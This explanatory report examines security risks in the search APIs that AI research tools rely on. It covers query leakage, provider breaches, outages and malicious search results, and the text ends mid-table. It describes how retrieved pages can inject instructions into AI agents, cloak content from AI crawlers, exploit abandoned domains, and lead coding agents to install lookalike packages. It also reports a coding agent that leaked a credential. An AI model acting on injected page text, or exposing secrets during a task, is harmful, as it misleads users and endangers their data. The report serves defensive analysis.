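# Security of third-party search and retrieval APIs in AI research tools, and responsibility for their flaws

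## How an AI research tool uses an outside search service

An AI research tool is a product in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, searches for sources, reads them and summarises them to answer a question. A model on its own can draw only on its training data, so it needs a search engine to find anything newer. Running a search engine means crawling and indexing a large part of the web, so many of the companies that build these tools (the tool makers) buy search from another company. They use a search API, a service that takes a query from software and returns ranked links, extracts or page text. A retrieval API returns the content of a given page, document or database record. The outside company that runs either service is the search provider.

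If the search provider stores queries carelessly, returns tampered results or goes offline, it harms the research tool's users, who did not choose the provider and often could not name it. This is inherited risk, the risk that a tool's users bear because of a weakness in a service the tool depends on.

### From the question to the cited answer

In a hypothetical example, a drug company has started work on a medicine that acts on a certain protein, its drug target. The protein is described in textbooks, but the company has kept its interest in it secret. An analyst there asks a research tool which rivals have drugs against the protein, how far their trials have got, what side effects they have reported and when the main patents run out. The tool runs 30 searches and writes a report.

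An AI research tool could plausibly run thirty searches to answer one question. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for search with its Claude models, estimates one to three searches for a single-fact question and ten or more for comparative research. Fathima (2026), in *What Is a Web Search API?*, a guide from the search provider Firecrawl, says that one question often leads to dozens of searches.

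The tool's model usually starts by turning the analyst's question into search queries instead of forwarding it word for word. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* gives an example similar to the drug company's. When a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reading the results, it may send other providers a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025", using a term that the researcher never typed but that appeared in the first round of results.

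*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the loop at the core of this process. At each step the model either issues a set of queries or stops and answers, and for each query the search API returns a ranked list of results. The analyst's thirty queries therefore cover different questions. The early ones might pair the protein with a disease, but by the twenty-fifth the tool may be searching for one rival's compound and one kind of liver damage. Anyone who could read the queries in order would learn a good deal about what worries the drug company.

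The tool sends each query with some settings and a key that identifies the paying account. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran the same research agent on three commercial search APIs. Their configuration shows that an ordinary request needs only the query text, the number of results wanted, and options such as country, language, safe-search level or search depth. According to Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, Bing receives only the query, the tool's settings and the key, and uses the key only for billing and rate limits. This is more reassuring when an analyst uses another company's product, because the key belongs to the tool maker, than when the drug company built the tool and the key is its own.

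The query can also include details about the user. OpenAI does not pass on the user's IP address or account information, but it may share a general location, and if the user has switched on ChatGPT's memory feature, remembered facts can enter the rewritten query. In OpenAI's harmless example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants and the query becomes "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Sharing a remembered fact about an analyst's current project could be harmful. Removing names and addresses protects the user's identity, but it doesn't change the words of the query, which contain the drug company's secret.

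The search service returns a structured list of results. In Selvam and Ghosh's set-up, the model received up to ten results per search, each with a rank, a title, a web address, a domain, some metadata and a snippet, the short extract that search engines show under a link. Some APIs also return the full text of each page. Where they don't, the model picks the results that look useful and the tool fetches those pages separately, perhaps through another company. One question can therefore involve two outside services before the model reads a full page. Selvam and Ghosh fetched every page through Jina Reader, a retrieval API, whichever search API had supplied the link.

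The model then reads the results and writes a report with citations. These citations are an incomplete record of its sources, because a page can influence the report without being cited. OpenAI gives developers two lists, one of the sources cited in the answer and one of all the web addresses the model consulted, and notes that the second is often longer.

### The parties, and the two ways to buy search

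The analyst is the user, and the drug company, which adopted the tool and presumably signed an agreement, is the customer. The other parties are the tool maker, the model company that trained the language model, the search provider, the search provider's suppliers, and the website owners, who write the text that reaches the model. One firm can hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it.

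Tool makers usually get search in one of two ways. The first is to sign up with a search provider directly. The tool maker then holds the API key, chooses the settings, receives the raw results and can log or filter them before the model reads them. Customers can often find out who the provider is, because tool makers that handle personal data for customers commonly publish a list of their subprocessors, the other companies that handle this data for them. *Sub-processors we engage*, published by the AI assistant maker Unify, lists Tavily as the web-search API. A May 2026 list from the automation company Zapier (2026), since replaced, includes Bright Data for web searches based on customers' queries.

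In the second arrangement the tool maker buys a language model and switches on the search that comes with it. This takes a line or two of code. The model company's platform sends the queries and feeds the results to the model, and the tool maker sees much less. Anthropic returns the addresses and titles of results in the clear but encrypts their content, so apart from the short passages quoted in citations the tool maker cannot inspect what the model read. Microsoft withholds the raw results from developers and users alike, and supplies citations and a link to the Bing query instead. (It also sells a limited-access service, Web IQ, that Microsoft describes as returning results directly to the developer.)

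Built-in search can also hide who the provider is. After Anthropic launched web search for Claude in March 2025, the developer Simon Willison looked into whose index it used and found Brave Search newly added to Anthropic's subprocessor list (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic Trust Center*). To check, he asked Claude to search for pelican facts, and the ten results it cited exactly matched Brave's. A later copy of the list, kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas, has two companies under web search, Brave Search and TurboPuffer. Customers can therefore find these names if they know to check the model company's list as well as the tool maker's, but the entries don't show which company handled a given query.

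Which company receives a tool's search queries can also depend on the cloud platform the tool runs on. OpenAI's models come with a search tool that developers turn on with the name "web_search". Microsoft explains that on its Azure cloud, this tool uses Bing. On Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Web Search* describes a service that draws on Amazon's own index and stored copies of pages, and keeps queries inside Amazon's systems by default. A tool maker that moved its product from one cloud to the other could therefore send its users' queries to a different company without changing that line of code.

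Using Claude on Google's cloud adds another company to the chain. Search queries go to a third-party provider that Anthropic selects, and Google Cloud disclaims responsibility for what that provider does with them. The drug company may have a contract with the tool maker, and the tool maker may have one with Google, but the thirty queries go to a firm that neither the drug company nor the tool maker chose. This report later discusses models for deciding who is responsible for such a firm's failures.

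Search results are harder to trace beyond the provider that returns them. Some providers run their own index. Others, as Fathima notes, depend on a single upstream search engine, whose policies and outages affect their results and uptime. The upstream engine may not have agreed to the arrangement. SerpApi copies Google's results and resells them as structured data, and Google sued it. A federal judge dismissed the case on 20 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself*.

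ChatGPT seems to use several search providers. For OpenAI's business and university customers, *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a destination for queries, which OpenAI sends on its own behalf and without user, account or device identifiers. Peec, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, studied the labels in ChatGPT's server messages. Its *Where ChatGPT search results come from* (2026) counts at least eight outside providers besides OpenAI's own index, and says some of those providers copy Google's results. This is one vendor's reading of internal labels, so it is better treated as a lead than as a complete list.

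### Why one provider cannot stand in for another

Tool makers often treat search APIs as interchangeable if they yield equally accurate answers. Selvam and Ghosh tested this assumption by giving 100 hard questions from a public benchmark to one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They varied only the search API (Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl) and kept the prompt, page-fetching service and step limit fixed. A second model then judged whether the text of each result the agent had seen was enough to answer the question correctly. One author checked a sample of 180 labels by hand and agreed with about 94% of those that were clear enough to judge.

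| Out of 100 questions | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Search results alone supported the right answer | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Support appeared only after the agent opened a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent tried to open at least one page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| At least one search result contradicted the right answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |

The values in the top row are nearly the same across the three setups, but those in the other rows vary. Before opening any page, the agent had usable evidence on almost twice as many questions with Brave as with the other two. It opened pages more often with Firecrawl. The setups also differed in which questions the agent got right. It answered only 10 correctly with all three, but 44 with at least one.

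Brave returned far more text per question than Firecrawl, a median of 7,810 tokens (word fragments) against 2,704, and the study cannot separate the effect of more text from that of better search. It also does not show that the three services are equally accurate. With 100 questions, the true accuracy gap between Brave and Tavily could be as large as nine questions in either direction. The 14-question gap in visible evidence is more certain, with a plausible range of 4 to 24.

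Selvam and Ghosh call search APIs "decision surfaces", meaning that the model relies on the returned list to decide whether to answer, search again or open a page. They measured no attacks, but this reliance has a fairly direct consequence for security. If a tool maker tests its product against malicious pages using one provider, then switches to another because accuracy held up, the model reads different text and opens a different number of pages, so the old test no longer covers the product.

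### Flaws, harmful content and poor results

Suppose the analyst's report wrongly states that a rival's compound is safe for the liver. This could happen in at least three different ways.

An intruder may have used a security flaw to break into the search provider and alter its index. A security flaw is a weakness in a service, or in the connection to it, that lets someone read, change or block what they have no right to. The provider can repair this flaw.

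The provider may also work as designed and return harmful content, meaning a page that someone wrote to deceive. Chen and colleagues model attackers who publish pages and get them to rank, without access to the search engine's ranking or the research tool. These attackers can also write the snippet, since search engines may take it from a description that the website owner supplies. One form of the attack is prompt injection, text in retrieved material that a model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from fabricated evidence, because a model can reject an injected instruction and still repeat a false claim from the page. The section on harmful content covers how often each happens.

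The third possibility is a poor result with no attack involved. One benchmark question asked how many times the singer Blake Shelton won the television contest *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and 2023. The correct answer is five. In the Brave run, one snippet listed the five winning seasons, but nearby snippets repeated his lifetime total of nine, and the agent answered nine without opening any page. It gave the same wrong answer with Tavily and Firecrawl.

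All three appear to the analyst as a confident sentence with a citation, but each needs a different fix from a different party. A poor result is not evidence that a provider is insecure.

Security people sort flaws by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read the thirty queries and the results. It depends on every company that receives them and on how long each keeps them, so promises about retention matter. Integrity means that nobody alters the queries or the results without authority, either in the provider's systems or in transit. If the provider delivers a deceptive page unaltered, integrity in this narrow sense is intact, but the analyst's report is still wrong.

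Availability means that the service responds when the tool calls it. Partial outages are harder to notice than total ones. In Selvam and Ghosh's ordinary run, 28 of 360 attempts to fetch a page failed. AWS explains that when Amazon's service has no stored copy of a page, the model may tell the user so or may answer from the best information it has. In the second case, the analyst gets a report that looks complete but lacks whatever the missing page would have added.

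## What a search provider can leak or lose

Encryption protects the drug company's thirty queries while they travel, but a search engine has to read a query to answer it. Once the queries arrive, their secrecy depends on the provider's software, staff and suppliers, and on what the provider logs. The research tool also depends on the provider keeping the service running.

### How ordinary queries add up to a secret

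Suppose the analyst uses the research tool several times over six weeks, and the tool sends the search provider a series of queries about a drug target, "Protein X", among many other queries. A student could have typed any one query in the series, but is unlikely to have typed them all.

| When | Query | What a reader of the log could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | protein X inhibitors clinical trials 2026 | Somebody is surveying drugs against the protein, perhaps for an essay |
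| Week 1 | protein X inhibitor liver enzymes phase 2 | The person is worried about liver damage |
| Week 1 | protein X inhibitor patent expiry Japan | The interest is commercial and includes Japan |
| Week 3 | once-daily tablet poorly soluble inhibitor | There is a compound, it is meant to be a tablet, and it dissolves badly |
| Week 6 | contract manufacturer phase 1 tablets Belgium | A first trial in people is close, and the company may be in or near Belgium |

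By week 6, someone reading the query log knows that an unannounced drug exists, what is wrong with it and roughly when patients will first take it, even though no query contains the company's name.

The reader could then look for the company's name by elimination. Say 1,000 companies do this kind of research. If one in five works on the disease, one in five of those makes tablets of this sort, and one in ten of those has plans in Japan, the list shrinks from 1,000 to 200, then 40, then four. These proportions are invented, and a real list would probably shrink more slowly because real clues overlap. But one job advertisement for a chemist who knows protein X might be enough to identify the company.

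Someone reading the queries also has to work out which ones belong together. When the API key belongs to the tool maker, the provider receives the queries of all the tool's users in one stream. This makes one analyst's queries only slightly harder to pick out, because a research tool sends its queries in bursts of a few minutes, and the name of a rarely searched protein links one burst to the next. If the drug company uses its own key, the key already groups the company's queries together.

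Removing names from search logs does little to hide who made the searches. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 of its users for researchers to study, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at The New York Times traced one user through her searches for local tradesmen and for people who shared her surname. Language models can now do similar work. Risky Bulletin's *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their past comments* reported on research into identifying people from what they had written online.

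The drug company may also lose a lot even if nobody identifies it, because a rival would want to know that someone is about to test a tablet against that protein.

### Queries that the provider keeps

Search providers have ordinary reasons to log queries, such as billing by the query, tracing faults, looking for abuse and improving their ranking. But an intruder who obtains a six-week log gets the whole table above, compared with only a row or two if the provider wipes the log every night.

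Microsoft left a log of this kind open in September 2020. Researchers at the review site WizCase found a server holding data from the Bing mobile app, including the text and time of each search and, for users who had location switched on, rough coordinates. Microsoft fixed the server's configuration and described the exposed data as limited and de-identified, but the AOL case had shown that de-identified searches can still reveal who made them.

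Providers can easily forget copies of data they made for a secondary purpose. Together AI, which runs open models for other companies, kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly from four days in June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the private store holding the samples. Together's scanner caught the mistake and the company reverted the change, but an intruder had already downloaded the samples, searched them for passwords and keys, and tried using some of those credentials.

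The people whose data leaks in this way may never have heard of the company that lost it. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports a breach in which users of the note-taking product Notion had chats exposed through Fireworks AI, a supplier. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, describes a larger exposure at the AI platform 302.ai, which included business documents as well as private chats. (The 17.6 million is a count of files, so it doesn't tell us how many people or companies the leak affected.)

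Many providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store requests or responses after serving them. Together has since made it the default for new accounts. If a provider keeps the promise, an intruder can't read queries served before the break-in, but queries that arrive while the intruder has access are still exposed. NEAR AI, another model host, describes an example in its *Security Incident Report* (2026). An attacker took control of a server through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that runs the company's models. On 8 November the attacker could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the service's confidential mode. The company found no indication that the attacker had reached stored conversations or uploaded files in its older Private Chat product.

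A provider can also leak one customer's data to another. It usually serves many customers from the same machines and relies on software to keep their data separate. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. A similar bug at a search provider could show one tool maker's recent queries on another's account page. A leaked API key can break this separation too. NEAR AI found that logs had exposed two customers' keys and revoked them. Someone with a stolen search key could run searches at the tool maker's expense and possibly read past queries, if the account page lists them.

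### The Dragos experiment

Companies can disclose only the leaks they know about. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a search for others. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security firm Dragos, and his team put secrets in about two million prompts, sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, and watched for anyone who used the secrets.

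The secrets included passwords, web addresses, references to private code repositories and access keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each secret went into one prompt, to one provider, and that Moore controlled the systems on which anyone would have to try it. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every action. If somebody tried a key, somebody had read the prompt, and Dragos could look up which prompt it was, which model and router had handled it, and which privacy setting it carried. (The section on technical controls returns to planted secrets as a way of monitoring suppliers.)

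The team also traced the route each prompt took. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, requests contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly broken requests. Each router wrapped the error message from the next one, and the nested messages revealed the chain of routers. Of about 2,000 routes Dragos traced this way, several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

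#### Three break-ins

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three companies that host AI models. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. None of the companies knew until Dragos told them, and one had been unaware for about four months.

In the largest breach, Dragos had sent roughly 200 AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each key in a single request. The attacker took all of those requests and tested some keys within hours. One key that Dragos planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later. The attacker used the keys to list storage folders, search for more credentials and try to create new user accounts to keep access. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that secrets sent to two of the three providers turned up together on a single rented server,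 which suggests that one attacker broke into both.

The planted prompts travelled alongside those of paying customers. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos concluded the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' prompts too. This inference is fairly safe, since the attackers had no obvious way to tell the planted prompts from the real ones.

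Some of the secrets stolen in the two smaller breaches came from requests marked for zero data retention. The largest breach could explain how. Some of the keys stolen in it came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. An attacker in that position has the request before the provider decides whether to store it. In Moore's words, "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." KBY Technologies rightly treats this explanation as Dragos's reading of the pattern, since nobody has published a confirmed cause.

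#### Readers who didn't need to break in

Resellers of access to models can also read users' prompts. On one online marketplace, which sends requests to the reseller with the lowest price, some sellers undercut the rest, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them, typing each attempt by hand.

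A customer could reach this marketplace without choosing it. One of the planted keys that the person in France tested had gone to a different router, which was quietly forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding the traffic.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. Prompts sent to an American company that hosted the lab's models set off the same automatic visits.

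MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, offered an explanation for visits of this kind in a notice of 24 November, summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some zero-retention requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company says it has turned off this address collection and opening on the forwarding routes it has confirmed, and has deleted the recorded addresses. It also says it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

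An automatic scanner could explain thousands of opened links, but it is a weaker explanation for another episode. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. Dragos hasn't publicly tied that chat to MiniMax, and the two accounts may concern different companies.

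#### What happened next

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many model hosts, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers, notified the customers who may have been affected and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter included some of the 125 as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of proven violations. It says the tests found no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it dropped, and Dragos has not named the three that attackers broke into, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are the same companies.

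Customers had therefore relied on a label that OpenRouter no longer trusted for 125 endpoints. The company is adapting Dragos's method to run its own checks, and an endpoint must pass validation to regain its status.

### What the experiment means for search

Dragos tested services that run AI models, so its results don't measure breaches at search providers. It detected three break-ins, but calculating a breach rate for model hosts would require a representative sample. The true number among the tested services could be higher, because the method detects a theft only when the thief uses a stolen secret.

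This matters for search queries. Thieves revealed themselves by trying AWS keys and passwords, which are worth stealing and leave a trace when used. The analyst's query about a poorly soluble tablet contains no credentials, so a rival could read it and change its own research plans without leaving a trace on anyone's server. An experiment like Moore's would miss that theft unless the same intruder also tried a planted key.

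A large American provider, which The Hacker News doesn't name, kept visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos had sent it in a single request to the provider's search endpoint. This is good evidence that the provider kept part of one query for two months after the search, but weak evidence that anyone was reading queries, because crawlers routinely revisit addresses they know. If the analyst's tool ever put a private document link into a query, a crawler might add that link to the addresses it visits.

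Search queries can probably leak the same way the prompts did. Routers decrypt a prompt at each hop to decide where to send it, and a search provider that buys results from an upstream engine must likewise give that engine a readable query. A zero-retention promise from the first company binds only that company, unless its contract with the next one says otherwise (covered in the section on contracts). The drug company doesn't know the upstream firm is involved, so it can't check that firm's promises.

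Finally, a research tool needs a model host as well as a search provider. After each search, the tool sends the model the analyst's question, the queries so far and the results. Anyone who copied these requests at the host would have the drug company's secret in a more convenient form than the search provider sees. Vetting only the search provider would not address this risk.

### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

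In autumn 2025, some website owners found what looked like other people's ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a free tool that shows site owners which searches brought up their pages. Ars Technica reported this in November, drawing on the work of Jason Packer, a web analytics consultant. Some entries were longer than 300 characters. One seemed to come from an office manager planning how to tell staff to return to the office.

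Packer thought that a faulty ChatGPT page had been adding its own web address to the front of users' prompts and sending the result to Google as a search. Google broke the address into words such as "openai" and "chatgpt". Owners of sites that ranked for those words saw the full search, including the prompt, in their reports.

OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had resolved a glitch that briefly affected how "a small number of search queries were routed". It did not confirm Packer's view that it had been taking results from Google, and it gave no figure for the number of people affected. (This was a separate matter from the shared ChatGPT conversations that turned up in Google results in the summer of 2025. Users had made those public themselves, many without realising what that meant.)

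If Packer is right, the fault was in how ChatGPT formed and sent its searches; there was no break-in, and Google's reporting tool worked as designed. The case still shows a risk of using an outside search service, because the provider may have its own reasons to show queries to other people. If the analyst's question had leaked the same way, the drug company's interest in protein X could have appeared in a stranger's web statistics.

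### How much is known about search providers

Few breaches at companies that sell search to AI tools are public. The Bing app log exposed searches, but they were consumers' searches from a phone app. Firecrawl, a retrieval service, disclosed a serious flaw in December 2024. A malicious website could redirect Firecrawl's page-fetching software to addresses inside the private network where it ran, and the software would return whatever it found there. Firecrawl fixed its cloud service and reported that the flaw had exposed no user data.

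This short list doesn't show that search providers are unusually safe. Three model hosts had intruders for weeks or months and learned of them from outsiders. I expect the theft of search queries to go unnoticed for longer, because queries rarely contain anything that triggers an alert.

Surveys of security weaknesses are a broader but much less precise measure. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Black Kite, a firm that rates the security of suppliers, found critical unpatched flaws at about 6,200 of 18,160 AI companies (34.2%). Black Kite generally examines the systems a company exposes to the internet and checks the software it finds there against lists of known flaws. This lets it cover thousands of companies without their cooperation. But an outside scan can wrongly flag a repaired system as vulnerable, and usually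 can't show whether a vulnerable machine holds customers' queries or only the company's marketing pages.

Black Kite also sells supplier monitoring, so it gains when buyers worry about suppliers. That is a reason to check its method, but not to discard the figure. The figure covers AI companies in general and counts weaknesses rather than break-ins, so it doesn't show that a third of search providers are leaking. A customer could still reasonably use it as a reason to ask a search provider how quickly it installs security updates.

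### When the service stops

A provider can also have an outage. On 23 May 2024, an outage at Bing disrupted web search in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, along with the search engines DuckDuckGo and Ecosia. Someone who switched from one of these services to another that morning may well have met the same fault. A backup search provider gives a tool maker little protection against such an outage if it buys its results from the same engine as the main provider.

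A provider can also withdraw a service permanently. Microsoft's Bing Search APIs had supplied ordinary search results to outside software for years. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would retire them on 11 August, which gave developers about three months. It stopped taking new customers and shut down existing access on schedule. Wired reported that some large partners, including DuckDuckGo, would keep their access.

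Microsoft directed everyone else to a service that lets an AI agent on its Azure cloud search with Bing. Wired reported that this service cost between 40% and 483% more, depending on the customer's old plan. The old APIs gave tool makers the raw results, but the new service withholds them, so tool makers that switched could no longer scan results for malicious text before the model read them.

Many tool makers presumably switched to another search provider. They had three months to repeat their security tests, since tests of one provider don't carry over to the next. They also had to read the new provider's retention terms and find out what the old provider would do with the queries it already held.

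## Harmful content in search results

A search provider that keeps every query secret and never goes offline can still give the research tool a page that somebody wrote to deceive readers. This can happen while the service is working as designed, without anyone breaking into it.

### How a deceptive page gets into the results

The simplest way to get harmful content into search results is to publish a page and get it to rank. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo et al., 2026) describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that exposed his private key. ChatGPT had based the code on an unreliable GitHub page that its search had found.

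A page can also mislead a model even if its author wasn't targeting AI. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 queries that ordinary people might type, collected up to ten Google results for each, and had a language model assess the sites. The model flagged 380 of the 8,933 sites (4.3%) as probable content farms, which publish shallow, keyword-stuffed articles to attract visitors.

Some attackers rely on lookalike names. Programmers install ready-made software packages by typing a command that contains the package's name. An attacker can publish a malicious package whose name differs by one letter from that of a popular package, with a convincing documentation page that gives the command to install it. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, may copy the command from that page. An attacker could deceive the drug company's analyst in a similar way, with a copy of a medical journal's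 website at an address one letter off.

Attackers can also take over the search ranking of an abandoned website. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, the site disappears, but a search index may keep ranking the address for some time. Whoever registers the name next can put new content there and inherit the old site's position. AIR Research Lab, the research arm of the security company AIR Security, calls this a "web hole". *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the lab checked about 2,000 queries and 6,500 sites, and found 36 sites that still appeared in search results although anyone could have bought their domains. One was thestackoverflow.com, which resembles the name of a well-known programming forum.

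These 36 domains were for sale, and AIR did not find attackers using them. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, notes that the lab described a possible route but gave no evidence of mass break-ins through it. The trade in expired names is large, though. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations. Most of these buyers probably want traffic or a resale profit. The biggest spender Infoblox identified used its domains mainly to stream pirated sport, but about 4% of them were also used to control malware.

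The drug company's field has many abandoned websites. A small biotech might close after a failed trial and let its domain lapse while journal articles and patient groups still link to it. A new owner could then post a rewritten summary of the trial, and the analyst's search for side effects might well return it.

Checking a page by hand may not reveal harmful content, because a website can show different text to people and programs. A program that fetches a page normally sends a label, called the user agent, that identifies the type of program, and the website's server can choose its response accordingly. The Hacker News (2025) described how the AI security company SPLX used this to serve one page to browsers and another to the crawlers of ChatGPT and Perplexity. On a site like this, an analyst who clicked on a citation to check a claim about liver safety would see the harmless version. Some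 retrieval tools also have a model summarise each page and pass on only the summary, so the tool's own records may not contain the harmful text either.

### How often search APIs return malicious pages

AIR published the largest measurement so far, the WebSec Benchmark, on 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, reports that the lab sent 4,719 coding queries to eight search APIs (Firecrawl, Tavily, Perplexity, Parallel, Exa, Nimble, Brave and You.com) and checked the more than 282,000 results they returned. The lab also loaded every result both as an AI agent and as an ordinary browser, to detect sites that treat AI agents differently.

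All eight APIs returned known-malicious content at least once. It appeared in 534 searches, at rates ranging from 0.8% for the best provider to 2.2% for the worst. If every API received every query, AIR ran 37,752 searches and the overall rate was 1.4%. A broader count that included content AIR considered only risky came to 1,026.

All the queries concerned harmless, ordinary tasks, such as fixing errors and choosing packages. In one case, a page built to rank first for cryptocurrency projects led to a code repository known as SolanaCry. The download link no longer worked, but AIR recovered the file from the Web Archive and tied it to criminal campaigns that use NetSupport Manager, a remote-control program.

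AIR's team wrote these queries, though Faisal calls them "real". The team started from 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents fixed problems on GitHub, took the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. That would make 42,500 queries, about nine times the number in the test, and Faisal doesn't explain the difference. Choosing the sessions with the most searching may have favoured obscure problems, where good pages are scarce and bad ones rank more easily.

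AIR has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a firewall for AI agents. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reported its funding two months before the lab published the benchmark. More importantly, AIR has not released its queries or its scanner, so outsiders can't check how it decided that a page was "known" to be malicious. The figure of 534 depends entirely on that decision.

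Even so, the central finding is easy to believe. The web contains malicious pages, and it would be surprising if eight large search indexes had excluded them all. The comparison between providers calls for more caution. Over 4,719 queries each, the best provider returned known-malicious content in about 38 searches and the worst in about 104, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. AIR also ranks the providers on its own safety index, where higher scores are safer. Firecrawl scored highest at 21.59, followed by Tavily at 18.59, and You.com scored lowest at 5.02. The top score is more than four times the bottom one, but the exposure rates differ less than threefold, so the index must include something besides exposure rates. Until AIR publishes its data, a tool maker would be unwise to choose a provider by this ranking.

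### The risk over thirty searches

The analyst's tool ran thirty searches for a single question, so the risk per question can be much higher than the risk per search. If each search independently has a probability p of returning known-malicious content, the probability that all n searches come back clean is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the best provider's rate of one search in 125, the probability of at least one bad search in thirty is 1 − 0.992^30, or about 21%.

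| Number of searches | At 0.8% per search | At 1.4% per search | At 2.2% per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| 30 | 21% | 34% | 49% |
| 100 | 55% | 76% | 89% |

On these figures, switching from the worst provider to the best would cut the risk for one report from about a half to about a fifth. An analyst who ran several such reports would probably still encounter a malicious result.

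These numbers are almost certainly too high because they assume that searches are independent. Thirty searches for one report often return the same pages. If all thirty returned identical results, the chance of exposure would be no higher than for one search.

Malicious pages also cluster by topic. If a tenth of all topics had a rate of 22% per search and the rest had none, the average would still be 2.2%, but only about 10% of thirty-search reports would involve at least one malicious page, instead of 49%. Those reports would all be on the dangerous topics, where exposure would be almost certain. A customer would need to know which kind of topic its staff research, and AIR's average doesn't show that.

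Rates for coding queries also probably do not apply to drug research. Attackers have a good reason to target programmers, whose tools may run whatever they download. Pages about protein inhibitors offer fewer chances to install malware, so the rate of known-malicious results may be lower there. But health topics attract people who sell useless treatments, and a malware scanner would pass their pages as clean. Dong and colleagues put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to a small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without Google search. Search changed 46 of the answers. The researchers read these cases and found that in most of them the model had become more likely to accept a risky treatment, often because of sources such as anecdotal blogs.

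Finally, exposure is not the same as harm. The malicious page may sit seventh in a list from which the model opens only the second result, or its download link may be dead, as SolanaCry's was. If the model does read the page, the outcome depends on what the tool can do. Antipov makes this point about web holes: an assistant that only summarises pages may give a distorted answer, while one that can run commands may execute an attacker's code on the user's machine. The analyst's research tool only writes reports, so the main danger is a wrong report. (If the tool can also reach private files, an injected instruction might send them out, which the section on faults between tool and service covers.)

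### How often one bad page changes the answer

Researchers have measured this step separately by giving the model a bad page and reading its answer. Dong and colleagues built 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. Each case pairs a harmless question with a fake web page, written by a model, that could push the answer in a particular bad direction. The agent searched Google, and the researchers added the fake page after the five real results of its first search. They ran every case three times, and a second model marked the answers against a checklist. That model and two human reviewers all agreed on 95% of a sample of 200 answers.

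The paper tests 17 models in two simple agent designs, and five of those models in a third. The simplest agent searches once, using the question word for word. In the second design, the model chooses its own searches. The third, "deep research", splits the question into parts, searches for each and decides whether to search further. This is the closest to what the drug company's analyst uses. The table shows how often the answer contained the bad outcome.

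| Model | One search | Model chooses searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
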